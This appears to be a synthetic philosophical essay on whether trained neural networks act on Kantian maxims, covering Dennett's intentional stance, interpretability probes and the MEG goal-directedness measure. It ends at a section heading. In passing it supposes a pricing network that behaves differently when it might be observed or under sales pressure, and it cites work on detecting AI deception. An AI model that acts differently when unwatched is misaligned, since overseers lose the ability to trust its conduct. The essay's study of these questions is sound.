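# Do Neural Networks Have Maxims? Predictive and Representational Grounds for Ascribing Them

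## What a maxim is, and what it takes to ascribe one to a neural network

In Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, a maxim is the principle on which an agent acts. It specifies what the agent does, in which circumstances, and for what end. Kant judged actions by their maxims, so he thought that when two people do the same thing with different maxims, one may deserve moral credit that the other does not.

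A neural network is a computer program that learns its behavior from examples or by trial and error, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Such networks now hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks. Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed guiding machines by Kant's ethics, which requires maxims to apply it to. Whether a trained network acts on a maxim, and what would make it that maxim rather than another, depends on what it is to have a maxim, and theories of mind conflict on this.

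### The parts of a maxim

In a footnote to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant defines a maxim as "the subjective principle of willing" and contrasts it with the practical law, the objective principle that binds every rational being. A maxim is subjective in that it belongs to a particular agent and depends on what the agent wants and how it sees the situation. Kant gives no procedure for formulating a maxim, so readers have had to work out its parts from his examples.

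The best known example is Kant's shopkeeper, who charges every customer the same fair price, even one who could not tell it from an inflated price, such as a child. Kant says this does not show that the shopkeeper is honest, because a shopkeeper could charge that same price either because a reputation for honesty is good for business or because overcharging would be wrong. Kant also considers a shopkeeper who loves his customers too much to favor any of them, but dismisses this motive as implausible.

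Mandle (2023) argues in *Maxims* that a maxim must therefore contain an end as well as an action, because otherwise the two merchants would have the same maxim. The prudent merchant charges the fair price as a means to the good of the business, whereas the honest merchant's end is charging the fair price itself.

An action and its end are not always enough to specify a maxim, as Kant's next example shows. Most people stay alive because they want to. Kant imagines someone who has lost all taste for life through grief and stays alive out of duty. Neither does it for the sake of anything further, so the action and the end are the same in both cases. They differ in their incentive, Kant's term for what the agent takes to be good about the action or its end. Mandle notes that when an action is a means to something else, naming the end usually reveals the incentive too. When the agent does something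 for its own sake, the maxim has to state the incentive separately.

Put together, a maxim has the form "in circumstances C, I do A for end E", with the incentive added where the end leaves it open. The two merchants' maxims then read:

- When a customer cannot tell a fair price from a high one, I charge the fair price, in order to keep my shop's good name.
- When a customer cannot tell a fair price from a high one, I charge the fair price for its own sake, because honesty requires it.

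Both maxims are permissible. Kant says that the prudent merchant serves his customers honestly, and he finds no injustice in it. But the maxims differ in moral worth, the credit Kant reserves for actions done because they are right. So a complete list of the prices two merchants charged might not be enough to tell whether either merchant's honesty had moral worth.

### The universal law test

Kant tests whether a maxim is permissible by asking whether the agent can will it as a law for everyone without contradiction. His standard example is someone who gets a loan by falsely promising to repay it. The maxim is "when I am short of money, I make a promise I do not mean to keep, in order to get a loan". If everyone who was short of money did this, lenders would stop believing such promises and would stop lending on them. The borrower would then be willing both to get money by a false promise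 and to live in a world where false promises get nobody any money. This is a contradiction, so the maxim fails the test and acting on it is wrong.

Whether the borrower would enjoy living in such a world is irrelevant. It is less clear what sort of contradiction Kant had in mind, and philosophers have offered three readings. On the logical reading, the practice of promising would disappear, so the borrower's action would become impossible. On the teleological reading, the contradiction is with purposes that rational beings have by nature. On the practical reading, which Christine Korsgaard defends, the action would no longer achieve its end. The practical reading works better for cases of violence. Killing stays possible however many people do it, but someone who murders a rival for a job in order to hold that job securely would not hold it securely if every candidate did the same.

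The practical reading also requires a maxim to include an end, because a tester who knows only the circumstances and the action cannot tell whether the action would still achieve its purpose.

### What Kant scholars dispute

Scholars disagree about what kind of thing a maxim is. *Recent work on Kantian maxims II* (Gressis 2010) completes a two-part survey of eight views. The first part (abstract on PhilArchive) opens with Rüdiger Bubner's view that Kant used the word in its ordinary sense, to mean a short precept of morality or prudence.

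Much of the dispute is about how general a maxim must be. A maxim might be the specific intention behind one act, or a broad policy from which many specific intentions follow. Onora O'Neill and Patricia Kitcher have held that only very general principles count, partly because the universal law test tends to give wrong results for narrow ones. McCarty (2015), in *Maxims of Action*, disagrees, citing a case from the *Critique of Practical Reason*. A man has made it his maxim to increase his wealth by every safe means, and he holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. From the general maxim and these facts he derives a narrower one, to deny any deposit that nobody can prove. Kant tests this narrower principle and says it would destroy itself as a law, since nobody would make deposits any more, though McCarty is not convinced of that. Kant evidently counted both principles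 as maxims.

McCarty's own account goes back to Christian Wolff, the most influential German philosopher of Kant's youth. Wolff explained action by a practical syllogism, which is reasoning that ends in something to do: x is good; doing y would bring about x; therefore doing y is good. He called the major premise, that x is good, the maxim. McCarty adds that the conclusion can also serve as a maxim. If health is good and regular exercise brings health, then regular exercise is good, and "I exercise every day after work, for my health" is a maxim of action that rests on a maxim about ends. Schadow, in *Acting for a Reason*, likewise places maxims in the practical syllogism and arranges them in a hierarchy. Anyone who ascribes a maxim has to choose a level in such a hierarchy, and the universal law test then applies to whichever principle they write down.

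A second dispute is about whether people always act on maxims. The common view is that they do, which *Do we Always Act on Maxims?* (Nyholm, 2017) calls the descriptive reading. Nyholm argues that this reading conflicts with common sense and with passages where Kant calls it rare and admirable to hold firmly to one's own principles. Nyholm instead proposes a normative reading, on which acting on maxims is an ideal that people would meet if reason fully controlled their decisions. Mandle quotes a lecture in which Kant says that a human being "acts always according to maxims", but in other lectures Kant speaks of actions that spring from impulse and inclination rather than principle. Gressis concludes that Kant must have used "maxim" in more than one sense, as Jens Timmermann has proposed, because no single sense fits everything Kant wrote.

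These readings raise different questions about a network. If every action has a maxim, any network that acts has one, and the only open question is which. But if acting on a maxim is an achievement, a network could act in complicated and useful ways without doing so, and whether it acts on a maxim at all is also an open question.

*Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types* distinguishes a maxim type, the principle in the abstract, from a maxim token, the principle as a particular agent has adopted it. It is easy to write down a type that fits a network's behavior, but ascribing a maxim to the network means claiming that it has a token of that type. The paper also argues, against John Rawls and what it describes as standard practice, that Kant's test applies to tokens, because what an agent can will as a law depends partly on that agent's beliefs. If that is right, judging whether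 a network's maxim passes the test would also require an account of what, if anything, the network believes.

### Why the question arises for trained networks

Programs that apply Kant's ethics already exist, and they avoid the whole problem by taking the maxim as input. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, built one in Isabelle, a program that searches for proofs and checks them. The user supplies a maxim as a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal. Singh then defines the terms of the test:

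- An agent *wills* the maxim if, in every possible world where C holds, the agent does A.
- The maxim is *effective* for an agent if, in every world, the goal comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim.
- The maxim is *not universalizable* if everyone's willing it would make it ineffective.

A maxim is prohibited if it cannot be universalized, provided that the circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. Given suitable definitions and a few facts about trust, Isabelle proves from this rule that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. Both mean knowingly saying something false, but their goals differ, since a lie works only if someone believes it and a joke does not need to be believed.

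The verdict depends on the goal, but Singh's definition of willing includes only the circumstances C and the act A. An agent who wills (C, A, G) therefore also wills any maxim with the same circumstances and act but a different goal, so each of Kant's two merchants wills the other's maxim. This is harmless in a system whose user has already specified the goal, but the definition would not help someone trying to discover the goal from the outside.

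*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) ties the agent more closely to the purpose. It writes a maxim as For(φ₁, φ₂), "I do φ₁ for φ₂", and stipulates that anyone who has this maxim does φ₁, wills φ₂, and takes φ₁ to be a cause of φ₂. The system turns one person's maxim into a law by replacing names with variables. "Karli makes a false promise to Jan in order to have money to travel" becomes "everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone". The user also supplies background facts: someone besides Karli wants travel money, promises bring in money only if people believe them, and people believe them only where nobody makes false ones. It follows that a false promise is not a means to travel money in the imagined world, although Karli wills that it is when she acts on her maxim.

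Olson's system assumes the process by which an agent arrives at a maxim, which Olson calls "a sincere limitation". A murderer's maxim might pass if someone entered the murder, accurately, as destroying a collection of cells. Singh has a similar problem with circumstances. The maxim "when my name is John Doe, I lie to get easy money" passes the test because so few people have that name that lies told on this maxim would still be believed. Kantians call this tailoring. Singh includes circumstances in the maxim but admits to having no rule for deciding which are relevant. Olson leaves them out for now, partly to prevent tailoring. Neither system can check whether the maxim it receives is the one someone acted on.

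Sanwoolu (2025) proposes that machines could supply the maxims themselves. Sanwoolu grants that AI systems lack the autonomy and free will that Kant required of a moral agent, but argues that they could still apply the universal law test, just as a child can tell the truth because a parent insists on it, without yet grasping why. Jonathan Dancy and Elizabeth Anscombe have objected that Kant's test doesn't explain how to form a maxim. Causing pain is wrong, for example, but it may not be wrong as a lawful punishment, unless a court convicted the person unjustly. People use practical judgment to tell which of these facts matter. Sanwoolu answers that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have a functional equivalent. Their self-attention mechanism weighs the parts of a text against one another, so it can distinguish the "lies" in "speak no lies" from the "lies" in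 "he lies down".

Seeing which facts of a case matter morally takes more than telling apart two meanings of a word, and Sanwoolu's 2024 trial with Google's Gemini gives only limited evidence that a language model can do it. Sanwoolu told Gemini that a man named Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for Harry's maxim. Gemini answered that Harry would use an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy, and judged that this maxim fails. Asked for other possible maxims, it offered three. The first, to use whatever appliances are at hand, would probably fail. The second, to use this oven because a better one costs too much, "might pass or fail depending on how it's framed". The third, to use it just this once while working toward something better, would more likely pass. Gemini reached no settled verdict on the act, and the story didn't say why Harry used that oven, so there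 was no correct maxim for Gemini to identify. The trial shows that a language model can compose maxims with some sensitivity to context, but not whether Gemini was acting on a maxim of its own when it wrote them.

That question is harder, and we can't answer it directly by inspecting a trained network. Suppose a shop lets a network set its prices, and the network charges every customer the same fair price. The shop's owner has the program and a record of its prices, but nobody wrote a maxim into the program. If the network can use language, the owner can ask why it sets the prices it does. But the reply is one more piece of behavior, and the training that shaped the prices may not have taught the network to explain them accurately.

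People's maxims are not much easier to identify. Kant held, as Mandle stresses, that nobody observes a maxim directly, and that even the most careful self-examination cannot rule out a hidden impulse of self-love behind an apparently dutiful act. In ordinary life people get around this by ascribing propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or intending something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides them broadly into belief-like attitudes, which are supposed to fit the world and are false if they do not, and desire-like attitudes, which are unsatisfied until the world fits them. A maxim involves both kinds. The prudent merchant believes that the customer is inexperienced, wants to keep a good name, and intends to charge the fair price for that reason. Anyone who says that the pricing network acts on the merchant's maxim credits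 it with states that play these roles, so any disagreement about what it takes to have beliefs and intentions also applies to maxims.

### Tools for looking inside a network

Researchers can get a kind of evidence about neural networks that nobody has ever had about a merchant, because they can record everything that happens inside a network while it works, change any of it, and run the network again.

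A network consists of layers of simple units. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the units after it. Training adjusts them gradually, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. The activations are the values the units take on for a particular input, so they change from one customer to the next. Neither the weights nor the activations are labelled with a meaning.

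Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a single unit, or a direction (a fixed pattern of activations across many units), that responds to one recognizable thing, such as a mention of money. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so features are hard to find by inspecting units one by one. Researchers instead train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activations from a large stock of candidate features, using only a few at a time. A transcoder is similarly sparse, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input, which lets researchers trace how some features give rise to others.

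A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information out of the activations, for instance whether the pricing network's customer is a child. A successful probe shows that the network encodes the information, but not that the network uses it, since a network can carry information that never affects its output.

Researchers test whether a network uses information by changing its activations. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, replace part of the activity in one run with the matching part from the other, and see whether the output changes. They might take the activity that marks an expert customer and put it into the run with the child. If the price does not change, it does not depend on that part of the activity, no matter what a probe can read there. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations, or subtract it, while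 the network runs, to push its behavior one way. If strengthening a feature for "this customer will tell others" changed the prices, that would be some reason to suspect that reputation affects them.

### What makes an ascribed maxim testable

Someone has to propose a maxim and then evaluate it, because none of these tools produces one directly. A useful proposal must be testable in two senses.

A maxim must first be definite enough for the universal law test to give one verdict. Gemini's second maxim for Harry is not, since according to Gemini's own output it might pass or fail depending on the wording. "The network gives newcomers low prices" states no end, so the test cannot be applied on the practical reading. A testable maxim specifies the circumstances, the action and the end, as well as the incentive where moral worth is at issue.

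The proposal must also be falsifiable. If its defender can reconcile it with any price and any finding about the activations, it gives us no information about this network in particular. Someone who claims that the pricing network charges fair prices to protect the shop's name should be able to say what would count against that claim. For example, it would count against the claim if prices stayed fair even when no customer could ever learn of an overcharge, in trials the network could not recognize as trials.

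A proposal can meet either demand without the other. "Low prices for newcomers" is easy to refute from the sales record, but the universal law test cannot be applied to it. The test gives a clear verdict on the honest merchant's maxim, but if Kant is right about hidden self-love, no observation of the merchant could establish that he acts on it. A defender who explained away every lapse could also keep the claim from being refuted. For a network, too, the second demand is the harder one to meet, because several maxims with different ends may fit the same record of behavior.

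What evidence could decide between them depends on what it is to have a maxim, and there are two competing answers. On the first view, which follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a network has a goal if the best way to predict its behavior is to treat it as a rational agent with that goal, and acting on a maxim requires nothing more. On the second, a network acts on a maxim only if it contains an intention with the maxim's content, represented in parts that combine as the parts of a sentence do, and that representation causes the action.

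## Dennett's view that a goal is whatever best predicts behavior

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) approached beliefs and goals by asking how people predict one another. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that people do this by treating each other as rational agents, and that any system whose behavior can be reliably predicted this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The essay became a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), and according to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online summary, he considered it the "flagship expression" of his position. Philosophers use the term interpretationism for the general view that to have beliefs, desires and intentions is to be well interpreted as having them.

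### The three stances

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical make-up. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the physical make-up and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. These predictions hold only while the thing works properly, so predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires the physical stance.

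The intentional stance is for cases where even the design is out of reach. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

For step 2, the predictor assumes the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the agent trusts. For step 3, the predictor starts with basic desires such as survival, food and comfort, then adds desires for whatever the agent believes is the best means to its other ends. The predictor also starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as needed. These steps seldom single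 out one action. A chess player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with any merit, and the predictor can use the intentional stance to narrow the prediction to those.

The same stances apply to the network that sets a shop's prices. The nearest thing to the physical stance is calculating each price from the weights and the customer's data, which would be exact but very laborious. The design stance helps only a little, because training rather than a programmer produced the details. From the intentional stance, the owner supposes that the network wants, say, to protect the shop's good name, and credits it with beliefs about whatever its input contains. If the input includes a customer's age but not whether the customer writes reviews, the owner can credit the network with beliefs about ages but not about reviews.

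Robert Nozick objected to Dennett's view by imagining Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would have no use for the intentional stance, so people would seem to be believers only from the viewpoint of observers with limited intelligence. Dennett replied that such Martians would miss something objective. They could predict the exact finger movements and vocal vibrations with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and Martians who failed to see this would have overlooked a real pattern. On Dennett's account, anyone can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is a matter of fact.

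### Why Dennett denies that goals are fictions

A method of prediction can be useful even if it refers to things that don't exist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote the closing chapter of *The Intentional Stance*, where Dennett sketches a consensus on which, "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", although people cannot do without talk of them. If the same were true of goals, every statement that a network acts on a maxim would be useful but false. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a middle position he calls mild realism and supports it with a test for when a pattern is real.

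Dennett's example is a set of six images, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed them all by the same rule, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, but with varying amounts of random error. Sending an image dot by dot takes 900 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no answer). For a fairly clean image, it is shorter to state the rule and list the exceptions. The noisiest image has so many exceptions that this saves nothing. By this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the complete list, even if no one has thought of that description. Giving each image a name and sending only the name does not avoid the need for a pattern, because a system with a name for every possible image would need names 900 bits long.

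People often accept some error in exchange for a simpler description. Dennett compares them to gamblers, who can make money on an imperfect pattern if they allow for its errors when setting their odds. He also uses betting to distinguish everyday psychology from astrology, because nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrologers' own elaborate system of patterns.

Dennett introduces goals with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. Some huge arrangement of cells would work as a general-purpose computer, and that computer could play chess. An observer who recognized it as a chess player could predict the grid by working out White's best move, instead of calculating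 the state of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. The prediction could be wrong if the program played badly or stray cells broke the machine, but it would take far less calculation.

On Dennett's view, a system can have a goal that isn't written down anywhere inside it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that the patterns of everyday psychology are real only if structures in the brain show the same patterns more cleanly. Dennett answered that many small processes can add up to orderly behavior, and that selection can favor a rule that nothing represents. A bird's wing, for example, conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. In another of his examples, a chess program keeps bringing its queen out early, although that aim isn't stated in any part of it. Dennett expected some version of Fodor's hypothesis to be correct for people, but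 he regarded it as a further empirical claim that could be false without making anyone's beliefs less real.

Dennett also holds that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power, which ordinary experiments can test by changing one thing and watching another. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what the sign means to passers-by predicts the crowd better than its color or lettering does. On this view, a network can act *on* a maxim, and not merely in line with one, even if no separate internal part holds the maxim.

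### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Dennett gives no measure of how well a goal predicts behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under MEG, a decision is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict the decision better than chance by assuming it aims at that outcome.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or right. The tester writes down a causal model with three variables: where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes, and whether it gets the cheese. The tester then chooses which variable to treat as the decision, here the mouse's move. The tester also chooses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, here +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

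MEG then models how an agent with that utility function would behave. An agent can have a goal and pursue it clumsily, so MEG doesn't only consider a perfect agent that always reaches the cheese. It compares the mouse with a range of model agents, one for each average utility possible in the situation. Each model agent achieves its level of utility and is otherwise as random as possible, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and a degree of competence. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) In a single decision, the model agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably it picks the best option.

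MEG is the score of the model agent that predicts best, minus the score of a random guess:

MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, which gives the probability that it picks each option in each situation, and π* ranges over the model agents. At each decision, d is the option the system picks, s is the information available to it, and n is the number of options. Σ sums over the decisions, and E averages over the system's behavior under π. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

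Suppose that the pricing network makes 120 sales, choosing between a higher and a lower price in each. The higher price is fair in half the sales, where the lower one would lose money, and the lower price is fair in the rest, where the higher one is inflated. The network picks the fair price 108 times. To measure how far the goal of charging fair prices accounts for these choices, we assign a utility of +1 to a fair price and −1 to an unfair one. The best model agent then has β = log 3, about 1.1, and picks the fair price with probability 0.9. Its average log score is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.33 nats per choice, while a random guess scores log ½, about −0.69. The difference is 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits, per choice, and about 64 bits over all 120.

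| Fair prices out of 120 | Nats per choice | Bits per choice | Bits in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 64 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 66 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.9 |
| 96 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 33 |
| 108 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 64 |
| 120 | 0.69 | 1 | 120 |

At 60 out of 120, which is chance, the goal doesn't help predict the network's choices. In the top row, a network that avoids the fair price nine times out of ten scores as high as one that picks it nine times out of ten. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the performance is an accident. They note that a minus sign for worse-than-random results would separate the two networks, and anyone who ascribes an end needs to add that sign.

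MEG connects directly with "Real Patterns". Listing 120 two-way choices takes 120 bits. Someone who knows the circumstances of each sale, the goal and the success rate can record the same choices in about 56 bits, so the goal saves 64 bits, which is the amount MEG measures. But stating the goal also takes bits, and MEG leaves these out. At eight bits a character, "charge the fair price" takes 168 bits, more than the goal saves on 120 choices. At 0.53 bits per choice, the goal would save that much after about 320 choices. With only the six lucky extra hits in the row for 66, it would take far more choices to save 168 bits. By Dennett's test, then, the weaker a goal is, the longer the record it needs before it counts as a real pattern.

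The 64 bits also measure evidence, because the record is about 10¹⁹ times as probable if the network aims at fair prices and succeeds 90% of the time as it is if the network picks at random. They aren't evidence for that goal over another that recommends the same prices.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated grid where an agent tries to reach a goal square without the wind blowing it off a cliff. As they mixed more random moves into the agent's behavior, its MEG score fell towards zero. In another experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to as many as four. They also trained a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior. The score for the real goal fell, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher, because the agent headed for the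 nearest goal squares, as it would if it wanted only those. So the goal that best predicts a system's behavior can be narrower than the goal its designers rewarded.

### From a goal to a maxim

Dennett's criterion extends to maxims, although he was not writing about them. A network acts on the maxim "in circumstances C, I do A for end E" if crediting it with that maxim predicts its choices better than any rival does. The interpreter works out each part of the maxim from what the network does and would do. C consists of the features of a situation that affect the network's choice. A is what stays the same through all the variations that make no difference, just as ordering shares is the same action whichever fingers the broker uses. E is the outcome the network keeps producing even when it has to change its action to do so.

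Past sales alone will rarely reveal E, because both the prudent merchant's maxim and the honest merchant's may fit them. Trials in which no customer could learn of an overcharge would distinguish the two. An interpretationist has good reason to count such trials, since the patterns that matter on this view are those that support predictions about new cases. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar problem with MEG, which measures a system only in the situations it actually meets. A spurious goal may do well there because it correlates with the true one. They leave distinguishing the two by intervention to future work.

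The honest merchant's maxim is harder to test with MEG, because its end is the action itself. If the tester allows any utility function over a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, since some utility function rewards exactly what the system does. The owner can avoid this by naming fair prices as the end in advance, as in the example. But MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if the network's decisions affect the shop's name only through which customer pays which price, the network must score at least as high for some pattern of prices as for the shop's name. The score therefore can't distinguish such a means from an end, so the owner needs cases in which fair prices stop serving the shop's name.

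A network that can talk gives the interpreter more evidence. Dennett points out that nobody could credit a creature without language with a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelet and lightly chilled white Burgundy. It is equally hard to see how a network's prices alone could show that it charges fairly "because honesty requires it". But Dennett warns that language also forces speakers to be more precise than they were before they spoke, as if a waiter asked someone who had ordered baked beans how many they wanted. A maxim that a network states in words may therefore be more precise than anything in the rest of its behavior. If two maxims predict equally well in every actual or possible case, then on Dennett's view there is no further fact about which one the network has.

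### Interpretationism about language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give the most detailed application of Dennett's view to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They begin with bibliotechnism, the idea that a language model, like a photocopier, passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. If so, any meaning in a model's output must derive from the text it was trained on. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to him because a causal chain leads back to an author who was writing about him. This holds even if the page blew into the copier by accident.

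Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism can account for new sentences. They imagine a simple program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its data and prints "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false, but it is meaningful because the name and the sentence structure both come from human writing. New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Suppose a model invents a creature during a conversation, gives it a name that nobody has used before, and keeps using that name for it. The name cannot get its reference from the training data. If the model has intentions, the reference is easy to explain, because the model refers to the creature in the way that people refer to things they have just named. Interpretationists can accept this explanation because they require only that intentions explain the model's behavior well. They don't require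 consciousness or any particular internal correlate.

This conditional argument shows what interpretationists can say about language models and gives others a reason to look for a different explanation. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* offers one, in which the names refer derivatively, through design intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reason in the opposite direction in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them, so the models' outputs have no literal meaning. Anyone who finds that conclusion unbelievable has a reason to take the models' intentions more seriously.

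Goals explain more about the behavior of language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act over long periods. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes an agent that holds many conversations over a day, which gradually lead to a party. Without the goal of holding a party, little would connect those conversations or explain their outcome. On Dennett's test, this kind of simplification is a reason to ascribe a goal, and it is easier to see here than in a single reply. MEG is uninformative about a language model if the tester measures it against the model's own text, for the same reason that it is uninformative about any system's own actions.

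List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses Dennett's approach to make a checklist for free will. An AI system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative courses of action, and controls what it does, in the sense that its intentional states are the causes that make the difference. It meets these conditions if there are good explanatory reasons to view it this way. List expects many people to find Dennett's own formulation "too interpretivist", because it seems to make agency depend on the observer, and so reinterprets it. Free will on this account requires more than having a maxim does, but an ascribed end should also meet the causal condition, so that the network would have acted differently if it had had a different end.

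In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers calls language models quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if its behavior can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists say the same about belief itself, but Chalmers's view, quasi-interpretivism, only stipulates what "quasi-belief" means and takes no position on whether language models have real beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the terms useful because they let people say, for instance, that Anthropic's model Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare without ascribing beliefs to it in the full human sense.

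A quasi-maxim in this sense would have circumstances, an action and an end, so we could apply the universal law test to it. We would be testing the principle that best fits the network's behavior. Kant's test also supposes that the agent *wills* the principle, and whether the network does would still depend on whether interpretationism is true.

### Thermostats and lecterns

Critics often complain that interpretationism hands out goals too freely. Dennett himself says that the intentional strategy works on clams, on apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even on lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting to find the best way to the ground. (A machine that finds every reply in a gigantic lookup table raises the same complaint from the other end, since its behavior could be as rich as a person's.)

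Dennett does not count a lectern as having beliefs and desires. We could correctly predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and merely chose the beliefs and desires to fit. MEG does not rule out the lectern by itself, because the score depends on which options the tester lists. If staying put is the only option, then n = 1 and the score is zero. If the tester lists five options, staying put or sliding in any of four directions, then staying put counts as the "best" choice every time and the lectern gets the highest possible score. Someone therefore has to decide which options are genuine before applying the formula. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites conceptual ambiguities in such measures as a reason to embed the measures in simulations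 of social practices.

The thermostat is a closer case, and Dennett counts it as an intentional system, though about the most degenerate one worth considering. He allows it perhaps half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. But even these have very little content, because the same mechanism, connected to different devices, could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. All one can really say is that when something is too F, the thermostat does K to make it less so. Suppose the device also had eyes to spot people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs it could do unchanged, and it becomes clearer that its states are about heat and about this room. Dennett sees the difference between thermostats and people as one of degree, though a very large one, with no point at which real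 belief begins.

This reply works better for maxims than for goals in general. "When something is too F, I do K, to make it less F" is too indefinite for the universal law test, because nobody can say what would happen if everyone did K. An interpretationist can therefore say that the thermostat has a goal but no testable maxim. The pricing network is a stronger candidate for having one, provided that it responds to enough about customers, goods and costs that its states would make no sense in another job.

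### Whether talk of goals is only shorthand

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, has warned that words such as "believes" and "knows" are convenient shorthand for describing language models but mislead anyone who takes them literally. Fundamentally, a model predicts likely continuations of text.

An interpretationist can agree that the words are shorthand. A description that is much shorter than the full account of the computation and still predicts what the model will do is what Dennett means by a real pattern. A person's brain also has a lower-level description that mentions no beliefs. Shanahan's warning is more effective against careless extrapolation. Someone who hears that a model "wants" to help may expect it to resent interference or remember a favor, as a person might. Each of these additional predictions needs its own evidence.

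But predictive success will not persuade someone who thinks that having a mind takes more than that. *Fictionalism about Personas* accepts that everyday psychology predicts language models effectively, but concludes that their personas are fictional characters the models generate. It objects that realists cannot explain how training would produce the mental states in question. Better predictions would not settle this disagreement, since both sides already agree that everyday psychology predicts the models well.

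### Behavior that shifts with the context

Predictions from the intentional stance depend on the agent having fairly stable beliefs and desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the stance helpful for language models but much harder to apply to them than to people or animals. A change of context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, this is because a model has to simulate the beliefs and goals of whoever is speaking in order to continue a story or a speech, so after its first stage of training it resembles an author with many characters.

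One response is to ascribe the states to something smaller than the model. Chalmers argues that the quasi-agent people talk to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. On this view, two conversations with conflicting goals are no more puzzling than two people who disagree. Philosophers have not agreed on this. Dung and Thormann (2026) leave open whether mental states would belong to a running copy of the model, a conversation or something else, citing Chalmers, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, among others. Chalmers also thinks that current models are consistent enough for interpretation to identify many of their quasi-beliefs, even if they have none in some areas.

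An interpreter can also write the context into the maxim. If the pricing network charges fair prices except when its instructions mention a sales target, the exception belongs in C. Such shifts are themselves a pattern, and a maxim that includes them predicts better than one that ignores them. But every exception makes the maxim longer, and by the test in "Real Patterns" an exception is worth including only if it shortens the rest of the description by more than its own length. A maxim with a separate clause for each prompt would be as long as the record of the network's behavior and would not predict its response to a new prompt. It would also be useless for the universal law test, because a maxim can pass that test merely by having narrow enough circumstances, as with the maxim of lying when one's name is John Doe. If the shortest accurate description of a model's conduct were of that kind,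 an interpretationist would have to conclude that the model acts on no maxim.

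## The view that a maxim must be an internally represented intention

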